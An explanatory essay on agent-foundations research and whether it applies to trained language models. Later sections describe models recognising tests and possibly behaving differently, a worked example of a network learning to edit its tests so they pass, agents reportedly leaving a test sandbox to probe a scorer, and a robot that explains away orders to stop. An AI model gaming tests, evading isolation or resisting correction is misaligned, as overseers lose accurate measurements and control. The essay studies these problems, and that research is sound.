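Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind for very small problems. In one problem, the agent chooses between two arms in each round. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities are reset every round by an unknown process. The agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Even if the first arm has done better for a thousand rounds, the agent doesn't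 switch, because a rival could be setting the probabilities to lure it into switching. If there is no rival, the agent can lose an average of up to 0.3 per round by staying with the second arm. Its choice also depends entirely on the ranges. If the second arm's range really began at 0.2, the first arm would have the better guarantee.

The Bayesian agents in this test did worse in their worst case, but each was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all allowed combinations equally likely would also play the second arm.

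Another of their tests involves a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world that is all, but in a risky world the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian starts with one. The table shows the median regret:

| Worlds | Bayesian's prior | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian |
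|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent risky | 99 percent risky | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99 percent risky | 1 percent risky | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1 percent risky | 1 percent risky | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Caution helps when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, but when most worlds are safe, the cautious agent plays the worse arm in about 99 rounds out of 100.

The test is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The reported regrets imply that the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian that knew which arm that was would avoid it if the chance of a risky world were above 4 percent, so a slightly less confident prior would have prevented the disaster. The true world was also in both agents' hypothesis classes throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior and doesn't test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing.

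The example shows that designers have to decide which uncertainties belong inside a set, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. They could have treated "safe" and "risky" as two separate hypotheses with prior weights, and the agent would have averaged over them. Instead, they put both in one set, which made the agent plan for the worse of the two.

### Plans that survive new information

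An agent that plans for the worst case can abandon a good plan halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, Copy or Reverse, and has Knightian uncertainty about which. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows. In Reverse, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

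When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" can't hurt. The agent's expected reward then depends on what it plans to say when the coin shows heads:

| Plan for heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to say "tails" however the coin lands. But once it has seen heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and nothing in the other, so an agent that considers only the present situation no longer has any reason to prefer "tails".

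Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution in the set. Its value for a reward f becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

where λ is the probability that the distribution gave to what has happened, and b is the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments. The value of b is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. With these numbers, the agent gets the values in the table again and keeps to its plan.

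A related method handles worlds that contain a predictor of the agent. Such a predictor can't be part of an ordinary hypothesis, since the agent would have to predict something that is simulating it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. With the payoffs that Aryal and colleagues use, an open box contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assumes the worst, the closed box alone guarantees 0 and both boxes guarantee 1. So it takes both, as the predictor expected, and gets 1.

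Kosoy adds a hypothesis under which a false prediction brings infinite reward. The agent never observes a false prediction, so nothing it sees contradicts this hypothesis. The worst case is then always a correct prediction, so taking only the closed box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1. Kosoy first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then noticed that the same result follows if a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which is how the theory represents an impossible event. Filan thought the infinite reward looked like a hack and found the empty set more natural.

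The method works only if the agent faces the situation that the prediction is about. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both when it sees a full box. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never proves the prediction wrong.

### Agents that look for themselves in the physical world

In all these examples, the agent is still outside its world and receives observations through a fixed channel. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction that removes the channel. Kosoy explains it in a second interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

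She starts by arguing that an agent like AIXI applies Occam's razor to the wrong thing. AIXI's hypotheses have to predict its own observations, so besides the laws of physics they need "bridge rules" that translate particles into camera pixels. Suppose someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera. AIXI could then consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel goes black, after which the constants of nature change. This hypothesis takes only slightly more code than normal physics, because "every pixel is black" is easy to state in terms of observations. A covered camera is very complicated to describe in terms of particles, and no physicist would expect the laws of nature to depend on it.

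A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the world as a whole and then looks for itself in that world. Each hypothesis covers the possible histories of the physical world, the possible outputs of every program, and how the two are linked. For example, the number on a calculator's screen is the output of a certain program, so an agent that is unsure of one is unsure of the other.

To find out whether the world runs a program, the agent compares what would happen if the program's output were different. The delivery robot's program takes in everything the robot has observed so far and returns an action. To test a hypothesis about its building, the robot compares what the building would be like if the program returned "left" on seeing a red door with what it would be like if the program returned "right". If the wheels would turn left in one case and right in the other, the world runs the program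 on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot sees a red door. If the building would be the same in both cases, the hypothesis does not predict this. Kosoy and Appel call this calculation the bridge transform, and it replaces bridge rules.

Unlike AIXI, such an agent can represent the anvil, since a crushed computer no longer runs the agent's program. Its utility can also depend on things it never observes, because it is defined over which programs the world runs and what they return. But the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Soares's diamond-making machine would have to value computations that amount to diamonds, so simulated diamonds would meet its goal.

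The theory also limits what an agent can want. If R and R′ are two possible sets of running programs, and the programs' outputs are the same in both cases, the monotonicity principle requires that

$$R \subseteq R' \;\Rightarrow\; U(R) \le U(R')$$

An agent can want a program to run or be indifferent to it, but it can never want a program not to run. It can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of the world might be a rough version of a finer one, in which more programs run below the level of the known particles. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore assume that every unwanted program is running whatever it does, so it gains nothing by trying to stop one.

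Suppose one program amounts to a happy person and another to a person in pain. A physicalist agent could value the first, but it would see no benefit in switching off the second. Kosoy calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework and says that she and Appel don't understand it well. Much of what people want from a machine is for it to prevent bad things, so a theory that can't express this goal doesn't yet describe machines that do what people intend.

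Kosoy also says that the original article proves no limits on an agent's losses. She expects simple limits to hold if the agent can find out which world it is in through an experiment that causes it almost no loss, which excludes dropping an anvil on itself to learn what anvils do.

### A market in mathematical statements

Infra-Bayesian agents still have to calculate which case is the worst, and an agent with limited time may not finish. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016, addresses this kind of ignorance by giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

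The method simulates a market. For each statement there is a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that buy and sell tickets at the day's prices, while a theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. It uses the price of each ticket as the statement's probability. Traders who have bet well have more money, and so more influence on prices. Appel and Kosoy's learner uses a similar market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimist who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the market's errors must stay small.

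Logical induction guarantees that no trader whose program runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a particular digit of π, far beyond those anyone has computed, is a 7. If the market kept pricing such tickets at 15 cents, a simple trader could sell every one. About one digit in ten should be a 7, so the trader would average about 5 cents of profit per ticket, and its total profit would grow without limit. The guarantee rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. After the theorem prover has computed a digit, the price of its ticket moves to $0 or $1.

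Logical induction replaces logical omniscience with something a computer can achieve. Prices can contradict each other at any time, as any computable probabilities about arithmetic must, but they become consistent in the limit. None of the traders has to be right about the world. Diffractor and Vanessa cite logical inductors as an example of learning without realizability. However, the guarantee concerns the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

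The guarantee also covers only bets that the market settles. When an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, the market cancels every bet on the note the agent doesn't take, so a wrong price can last forever, as in the five-and-ten problem. Random exploration settles some of these bets, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a case in which the agent draws the wrong conclusion from exploring.

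Suppose that, besides the note it takes, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5 note. An agent that reliably takes the $5 note gets about $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 note gets about $10. The market can't predict which rounds are random, so the bonus in those rounds is the same whichever note the agent takes. The $10 note therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it.

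A harder problem arises from calculations that the agent has already done. Let b be a bit that the agent has calculated but a powerful predictor has not. The predictor considers 0 and 1 equally likely. If b is 1, the agent gets a $100 bonus if the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever b is 0. Always taking the $10 earns $10. Taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 earns $5 or $110, which is $57.50 on average. But once the agent finds that b is 0, it loses $5 by taking the $5 instead of the $10, and gets nothing in return. Once it finds that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. So it always takes the $10.

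People face milder versions of this. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, despite a small social penalty, so that refusing when they do have a secret won't reveal that they have one.

A Bayesian can solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a plan for both values of b. Garrabrant didn't know how to do the same for a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a prior it can return to. An agent that foresaw the problem before calculating b would want to replace its method of choosing, which he considers a bad sign for any theory of choice. Kosoy suggests treating the result of an unfinished calculation as Knightian uncertainty. She says that infra-Bayesianism deals with logical uncertainty "to some extent", and does better if the agent also has a computer to experiment with.

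## Does the argument matter for AI systems that are trained rather than programmed?

No company builds its AI systems from AIXI, reflective oracles or infra-Bayesianism. Engineers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, an automatic procedure, changes the weights little by little so that the network's outputs score better. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually gets further training by reward. Nobody writes down the model's hypotheses or prior, so it isn't obvious that a fault in AIXI's hypotheses affects such a model.

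### Two readings of the argument

Bensinger wrote in 2014 that separating the agent from its environment can be a useful simplification, but that "it leads to trouble when we build machines that presuppose it". On a direct reading, the argument applies only to machines that presuppose this separation. It predicts that they will misjudge the dangers and benefits of physical changes to themselves, as in the anvil problem.

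Garrabrant gave a different account in *Embedded Curiosities*, the 2018 post that closes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Embedded Agency series. He worried that people's basic concepts of agency seemed to be wrong, because they stop working once the agent is part of its world. Developers who still relied on those concepts when they built powerful optimizers would be in a bad position. He wasn't imagining real machines that fail because they are "too Bayesian", and in most cases he wasn't trying to connect a research problem to a specific failure. He doubted that researchers would sort the concepts out in the ordinary course of making systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of how they work. On this reading, a puzzle such as the five-and-ten problem is a symptom of a gap in the theory that may matter elsewhere.

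Bensinger, speaking as an observer of the research, took a similar view in a later forum exchange. A commenter had understood the research as an attempt to find a formalism for optimizers that wouldn't behave wildly once they interacted with themselves. Bensinger replied that a model is wrong if it breaks when an agent reasons about itself, and that a better one might clarify many questions about alignment. He added that this was an oversimplification and that the work also had some direct uses. He gave a made-up example of an indirect benefit. Developers use gradient descent to find optimizers that they couldn't design themselves, and the results are hard to understand. If people understood optimization better, they might rely less on this kind of search, and could then see more easily what a system was optimizing for.

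In a public reply to a critic, Soares compared the mistakes he worries about to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. If the marker is missing, a program can read or write past the end of the text, and decades later this is still a major source of security holes. He thinks the most likely result of a serious flaw in an AI design is that the system doesn't work. Another possible result is that it goes wrong so obviously that nobody wants to use it. He doesn't expect most such flaws to cause a catastrophe.

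A language model that correctly represents itself as a computer program, and acts accordingly, is evidence against the direct reading but not the indirect one. The indirect reading is hard to test because it predicts no particular failure. Its defenders have to show that better concepts exist and that developers could use them.

### Nobody programs the prior

The obvious objection to the direct reading of the argument is that nobody writes AIXI's prior into a language model. AIXI's formula excludes worlds that contain AIXI, but a network gets its assumptions from training. The training text describes how computers work, what a power cut does to them and how companies train language models. If representing itself as a language model helps the network predict text or earn reward, gradient descent can produce that representation without anyone planning it.

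The way a language model calculates probabilities supports part of this objection. The network gives every possible next piece of text, or token, a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because e raised to any finite power is positive, no token has a probability of exactly zero. Further training can therefore raise the probability of any sentence, including "this anvil would destroy the computer I run on".

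But a network can give every sentence a positive probability without having a true hypothesis about the world. The agent that believed a fair coin was biased also gave a positive probability to every possible series of flips, and it still swung between two false beliefs. A network has a fixed number of weights and can't fully simulate a world that contains it. The objection therefore leaves the argument's second premise intact, since a trained network is as much a physical part of its world as any other machine. The objection does, however, remove the reason for thinking that the network could never correct its picture of itself.

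The lack of an explicit prior also makes a network's assumptions harder to check. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay in defence of theoretical research, points out that engineers who know probability theory can identify what a system can't learn by checking where its prior is zero. They can do this for the delivery robot with two hypotheses about a ramp, but not for a network, which has no list of hypotheses to check. Researchers have to run experiments on a trained system to find out what it assumes about itself.

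### What models report about their own states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can detect changes inside themselves. Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept to a model's activations (the numbers a network calculates as it processes text), then measured how this affected what the model reported about its own state. In some situations, models noticed the added concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, although the results across models were complicated and depended on their later training.

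Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the thought experiment in which AIXI chooses to move its arm left but an electrode makes the arm move right. In Lindsey's experiment, words are inserted into a model's output as if the model had produced them. Some models could use a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own outputs from the inserted ones. If this result is sound, these models can sometimes detect that something outside their own computation has altered their actions.

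Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such conclusions may be premature. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the task didn't require access to the hidden states. In the other, a model has to detect tampering with its internal states. The models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models detected that something was unusual, but not where it came from.

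*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later addressed part of this criticism by changing a model's hidden states at varying positions while keeping the visible text the same. It also identified internal components that affected whether the model reported a change and which position it named. These results make it hard to explain the reports as guesses from the text. They don't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because a model that reports tampering when its hidden states change might also report it after reading something odd.

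Much of this dispute concerns privileged access, which means knowing one's own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an example involving temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. One group of researchers found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but another group found that the answer depended on cues in the sentence that any reader could use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to use information that the behaviour alone didn't contain. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

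Privileged access matters less for embedded agency than for the philosophy of mind. People learn that they have a liver, or that a blow to the head can change how they think, from books and from seeing what happens to others, not from introspection. Bensinger's complaint about AIXI was that it couldn't apply this kind of evidence to itself. A model that correctly infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote has used public evidence to learn about the process that produces its words. So the mixed results on introspection give little support to the idea that language models are dualists.

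A system that can correctly explain how language models work may still be wrong about why it made a particular decision, though. The same survey describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes. So an engineer who asks a system why it did something can't rely on the answer.

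### Telling a test from ordinary use

Developers test a system on the assumption that it will behave the same way once people use it. But a system may behave differently if it can recognize a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Checking for this ability shows whether the system has picked up facts about its own situation that nobody gave it as input.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, although the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), the models could still do this after researchers removed explicit signs of a test, so they must have used subtler differences.

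*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using linear probes, which are simple formulas that turn a network's activations into a score. The researchers trained the probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. When given one random prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model scored the test prompt higher more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the models use it. A probe could also succeed because tests tend to differ from ordinary requests in topic or style.

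What a model mentions can be a poor guide to what it can detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results that the UK's AI Security Institute obtained for two versions of Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified the test when asked afterwards** | 12.5 percent | 45.5 percent |
| **Mentioned the test unprompted** | 11.0 percent | 2.3 percent |

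A tester who only read the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when it was much better at identifying them. Asking the model whether it was in a test may have helped, because the question may prompt a model to think of things it hadn't considered during the test.

Suppose that a system takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 percent of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction d of all tests, the rate that testers measure is

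$$0.02 \times (1 - d)$$

Testers would find about 175 shortcuts in 10,000 tests if d were 12.5 percent, but about 109 if d were 45.5 percent. The system would look considerably safer at the higher value, although its behaviour in ordinary use hadn't changed.

It is less clear whether real systems behave like this, and the same paper describes conflicting results. When some researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal representation of being in a test, its behaviour on safety questions changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Others added explicit remarks about being in a test to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

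This evidence weakens the direct reading but also creates a problem for designers. Unlike a dualistic agent, the models have access to some facts about their situation. But someone who treats a test as only a question and an answer assumes that the model can't tell it is being tested. The false assumption is then in the tester's theory, and people can correct it if they notice it.

### Where the assumptions remain in training

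The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, still describes an agent outside its world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2019 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, where he too compared the environment to a video game. Training adjusts the weights to increase V(π), the total reward expected over an episode (one run of a task) from the policy π that the weights produce. The mathematics takes the rewards as given and treats episodes as separate. But in a data centre, a program calculates each reward from files on a computer, and an agent with enough access might be able to change both.

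For example, suppose a network learns to write software and earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time. The network can also edit the tests so that anything passes. If it does this with probability p, its expected reward is

$$J = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.4$$

Let p depend on a single weight w through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Then the rate at which the reward rises with w is

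$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = 0.6\,p\,(1-p)$$

Suppose p starts at one in a thousand and each update adds this amount to w. It takes about 1,700 updates for cheating to become as likely as honest work, and fewer than 200 more to raise p to 99 percent. If p were exactly zero, the slope would also be zero and the network would never learn to cheat, just as a Bayesian never learns about a hypothesis with a prior of zero. The formula for token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so developers can't rely on this protection.

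The network in this example doesn't need any belief, true or false, about where its reward comes from. The engineers assumed that the reward measured working software, just as other engineers assumed that the pressure plate measured deliveries. Training then makes the network behave as if it had discovered their mistake. One forum post about MIRI's research distinguishes the parts of a system that its designers understand, such as the search procedure and training method of the Go program AlphaGo, from the reasoning that training produces inside the network. The training method can be dualistic even if that reasoning is not.

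Tests also depend on similar assumptions about isolation. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that, in July, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a test had reached an outside company's systems, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. The test relied on fixed channels between the agents and the rest of the world, but others existed. In this case, a false assumption about an agent's boundary clearly led to real harm. The incident is weaker evidence that developers need a new theory of agency, because computer security specialists have dealt with failed isolation for decades without one, and better barriers might have been enough.

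The assumption of a fixed agent also does not fully hold. It is nearly true of a single conversation with a chatbot, since the weights usually stay the same throughout. But companies may train later models on such conversations, so what one model writes can affect how the next one behaves. A model affects its successors more directly when it helps develop them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1 percent in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

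Suppose one model writes some of the tests for the next, and a gap in its training makes it overlook a certain kind of error. The next model can then make that error without losing reward. Evaluating only the first model's answers wouldn't reveal this effect. V(π) assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't include the effect either. Anthropic's figure doesn't show that such errors have been passed on, but it does mean that the developers can't treat a model and its successor as unrelated products.

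### Three things a theory might do

The case for theory depends on what people want from it. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to find out why researchers kept talking past each other about this. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for a research programme that includes embedded agency. Rice described three possible arguments for making it the top priority in alignment research:

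| What the theory would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Clear up basic concepts, even if it isn't precise | An imprecise theory helps people to align AI systems |
| Let people build a well-understood agent from the ground up | A precise theory exists, and people can use it to align AI systems |
| Predict the behaviour of any agent, including trained networks | A precise theory exists that covers all of them |

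All three also assume that safety work on machine learning itself isn't promising enough. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree with everything in the table and still prioritize that work over theory.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, state the difference between building and predicting in logical symbols. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict the AI system x to their satisfaction. Someone who wants to build an agent from the ground up needs

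$$\exists x\, P(x)$$

which means that there is at least one such system. Someone who wants to predict arbitrary agents needs

$$\forall x\, P(x)$$

which means that every system is like this. The first claim is far easier to establish, but it helps only if developers build the system that the theory describes. If they go on training networks, they need something closer to the second.

Rice and Manheim found no researcher at MIRI who argued for the more ambitious aim, though some critics seemed to assume that MIRI was pursuing it. John Wentworth, who works on similar problems, does pursue it, and he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure. A physicist could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but nobody can predict much about a tank of gas without using statistical mechanics to work out which details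 to ignore. With a comparable theory of agents, engineers would know what to measure in a trained network. One commenter on Rice's post doubted that anyone could have such a theory ready while very capable AI is still new.

A weaker argument, which Rice and Manheim call incidental utility, is that the research is useful because it reveals some ways AI systems can fail, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. The researcher Wei Dai has made this argument for decision theory. He has also warned that such research could make AI systems more capable sooner, leaving less time for safety work, and has given this as one reason he stopped doing it.

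### Building on an imprecise theory

Shah said in the podcast that the Embedded Agency series had brought him much closer to MIRI's view that "we are confused about how intelligence works". He nevertheless doubts that the research will help to make real systems safe. *Something like realism about rationality*, a set of notes on the debate, breaks his case into premises. In full, the argument is that:

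- It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
- Real advanced AI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories.
- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

A level here is a layer of description that lets people ignore the details underneath. A programmer who writes "x + y" can forget about the circuits that do the addition, because they almost always give the right sum. That reliability lets people build a search engine on logic gates, with many layers in between. Historians' theories of why England industrialized when it did are also useful, but only for questions close to the subject. A chain of ten independent steps holds 99.9 percent of the time if each step holds 99.99 percent of the time, but only about 35 percent of the time if each step holds 90 percent of the time.

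A commenter on Rice's post objected that every step up loses some precision under any theory. On this view, a precise theory is useful because people can work out how much precision they lose. Economists often keep the model of a perfectly rational person even though they know it is false, because they have some idea of how far off it is. A more realistic model can be less useful if nobody knows how its errors add up.

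Another objection drew on computer security, where an engineer can rely on an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, without an accurate model of every attacker. A theory of agency might support a similar argument without predicting behaviour in detail. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people build, and that an imprecise theory some levels of abstraction away from it can't make anyone confident in them. He would also be surprised if mathematical theories of embedded agents had error limits tight enough to be useful, since theories of how deep learning generalizes mostly don't.

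The regret bounds of infra-Bayesianism are a partial answer, because they are exact even for learners that have no complete true hypothesis. But they apply to particular algorithms, and nobody has shown that a trained language model meets their conditions. The gap Shah describes between the theory and the systems in use therefore remains.

### Is there a simple theory of reasoning?

The third of Shah's premises depends on what kind of thing intelligence is. In a widely discussed forum essay, the researcher Richard Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists describe momentum with short equations. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum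 "realism about rationality", and he linked his doubts about it to his doubts about agent theory. He thought the only known examples of intelligence, in brains and neural networks, were messy.

Some readers thought the example weakened Demski's argument. Biologists use the mathematical theory of evolution to explain why traits spread, even though it doesn't give the fitness of a particular beetle. Demski wanted a theory of rational agents at about that level of generality.

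Another exchange concerned multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The method that students learn is easy to describe and takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps but are far more complicated. A commenter concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, so the best reasoners may be complicated too. The reply was that a simple method is good enough if the aim is only to do the job in a reasonable number of steps. Both can be right, which would be awkward for agent theory, because a simple theory of good reasoning could exist without describing the complicated shortcuts that the most capable systems used.

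Demski answered that he could do without realism. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he denies that there is "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He does this research, now often called agent foundations, because he is still confused about reasoning and agency, and because AI safety seems to him "fairly hopeless" while that confusion lasts. He also thought that developers might reach high capability blindly, with a lot of computing power and enough tricks. If so, the success of trained systems shows that people can build intelligence without understanding it, but gives no reason to think they can direct it that way.

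Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and was now very close to the view he had criticized. He would even treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. This is a change of judgement, not a new result, but it shows that the arguments on either side have settled little.

### Other ways to get the same safety

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted in 2017 that AIXI and similar theories don't adequately describe how an AI system should reason, but he doubted that better theories would be useful. He knew of no complete set of axioms for reasoning that had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and his main example was AIXI. He estimated that mature research of this kind had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took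 place, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He still favoured funding some of it, partly because few others would.

His alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He relied on Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Christiano argued that a system doesn't need to understand people perfectly, because even a vague understanding is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. He compared the right interpretation of human wishes to the centre of a large crater. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will guide it toward the centre.

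Carey's robots show how a system could start with an error that human correction can't fix. A robot that considers only positive values for its action, +10 and +1, will explain away every order to stop, so more contact with people doesn't bring it any closer to what they want. Christiano's argument is most persuasive for errors that leave a system willing to accept correction. Whether trained systems make errors like the robot's is an empirical question.

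Soares replied to Dewey that understanding the basics had helped other fields choose the right tools. He cited Alan Turing's work on computation, Claude Shannon's work on information, and the use of Bayesian ideas to justify methods in machine learning. He expected that adding the right goals to a system late in its development would be especially hard when its designers can rely only on guesswork and trial and error.

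Dewey also predicted that if a lack of basic understanding left AI systems open to many unforeseen failures, some would appear before the systems became powerful enough to be very dangerous. Researchers could then notice them and turn to theory if they needed it. He made an exception for failures that occur only in very capable systems, such as a system that behaves well until it no longer has to. Models that recognize tests and agents that leave a test environment are early, visible failures of the kind he expected. It is less clear whether they call for a theory of agency, because researchers could also respond with better tests and stronger isolation.

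### Who does this research in 2026

The researchers are few and work in several places. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter and others extended the theory of AIXI and reflective oracles, as did Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google. In 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published results on efficient learning with partial hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues tested small infra-Bayesian agents. *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on the nature of AI agents to make powerful AI safer.

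The field is small compared with the safety work at AI companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind teams working on interpretability, risk assessment, oversight and several other subjects. Its online directory has ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents, the study of how an agent can modify itself without becoming misaligned.

Researchers in agent foundations don't agree about what kind of discipline it is. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as not really mathematics and not really science, and finds it hard to think of an experiment that would be relevant to his work. A commenter objected that without experiments, nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes anything real. In the same discussion, Altair wrote that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.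 Another commenter replied that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealized models with existing systems.

In an earlier post, *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair wrote that one more person would do more good by working to slow down AI than by joining the field. He kept working on theory because he believed it was what he did best, and he hoped others would handle policy.
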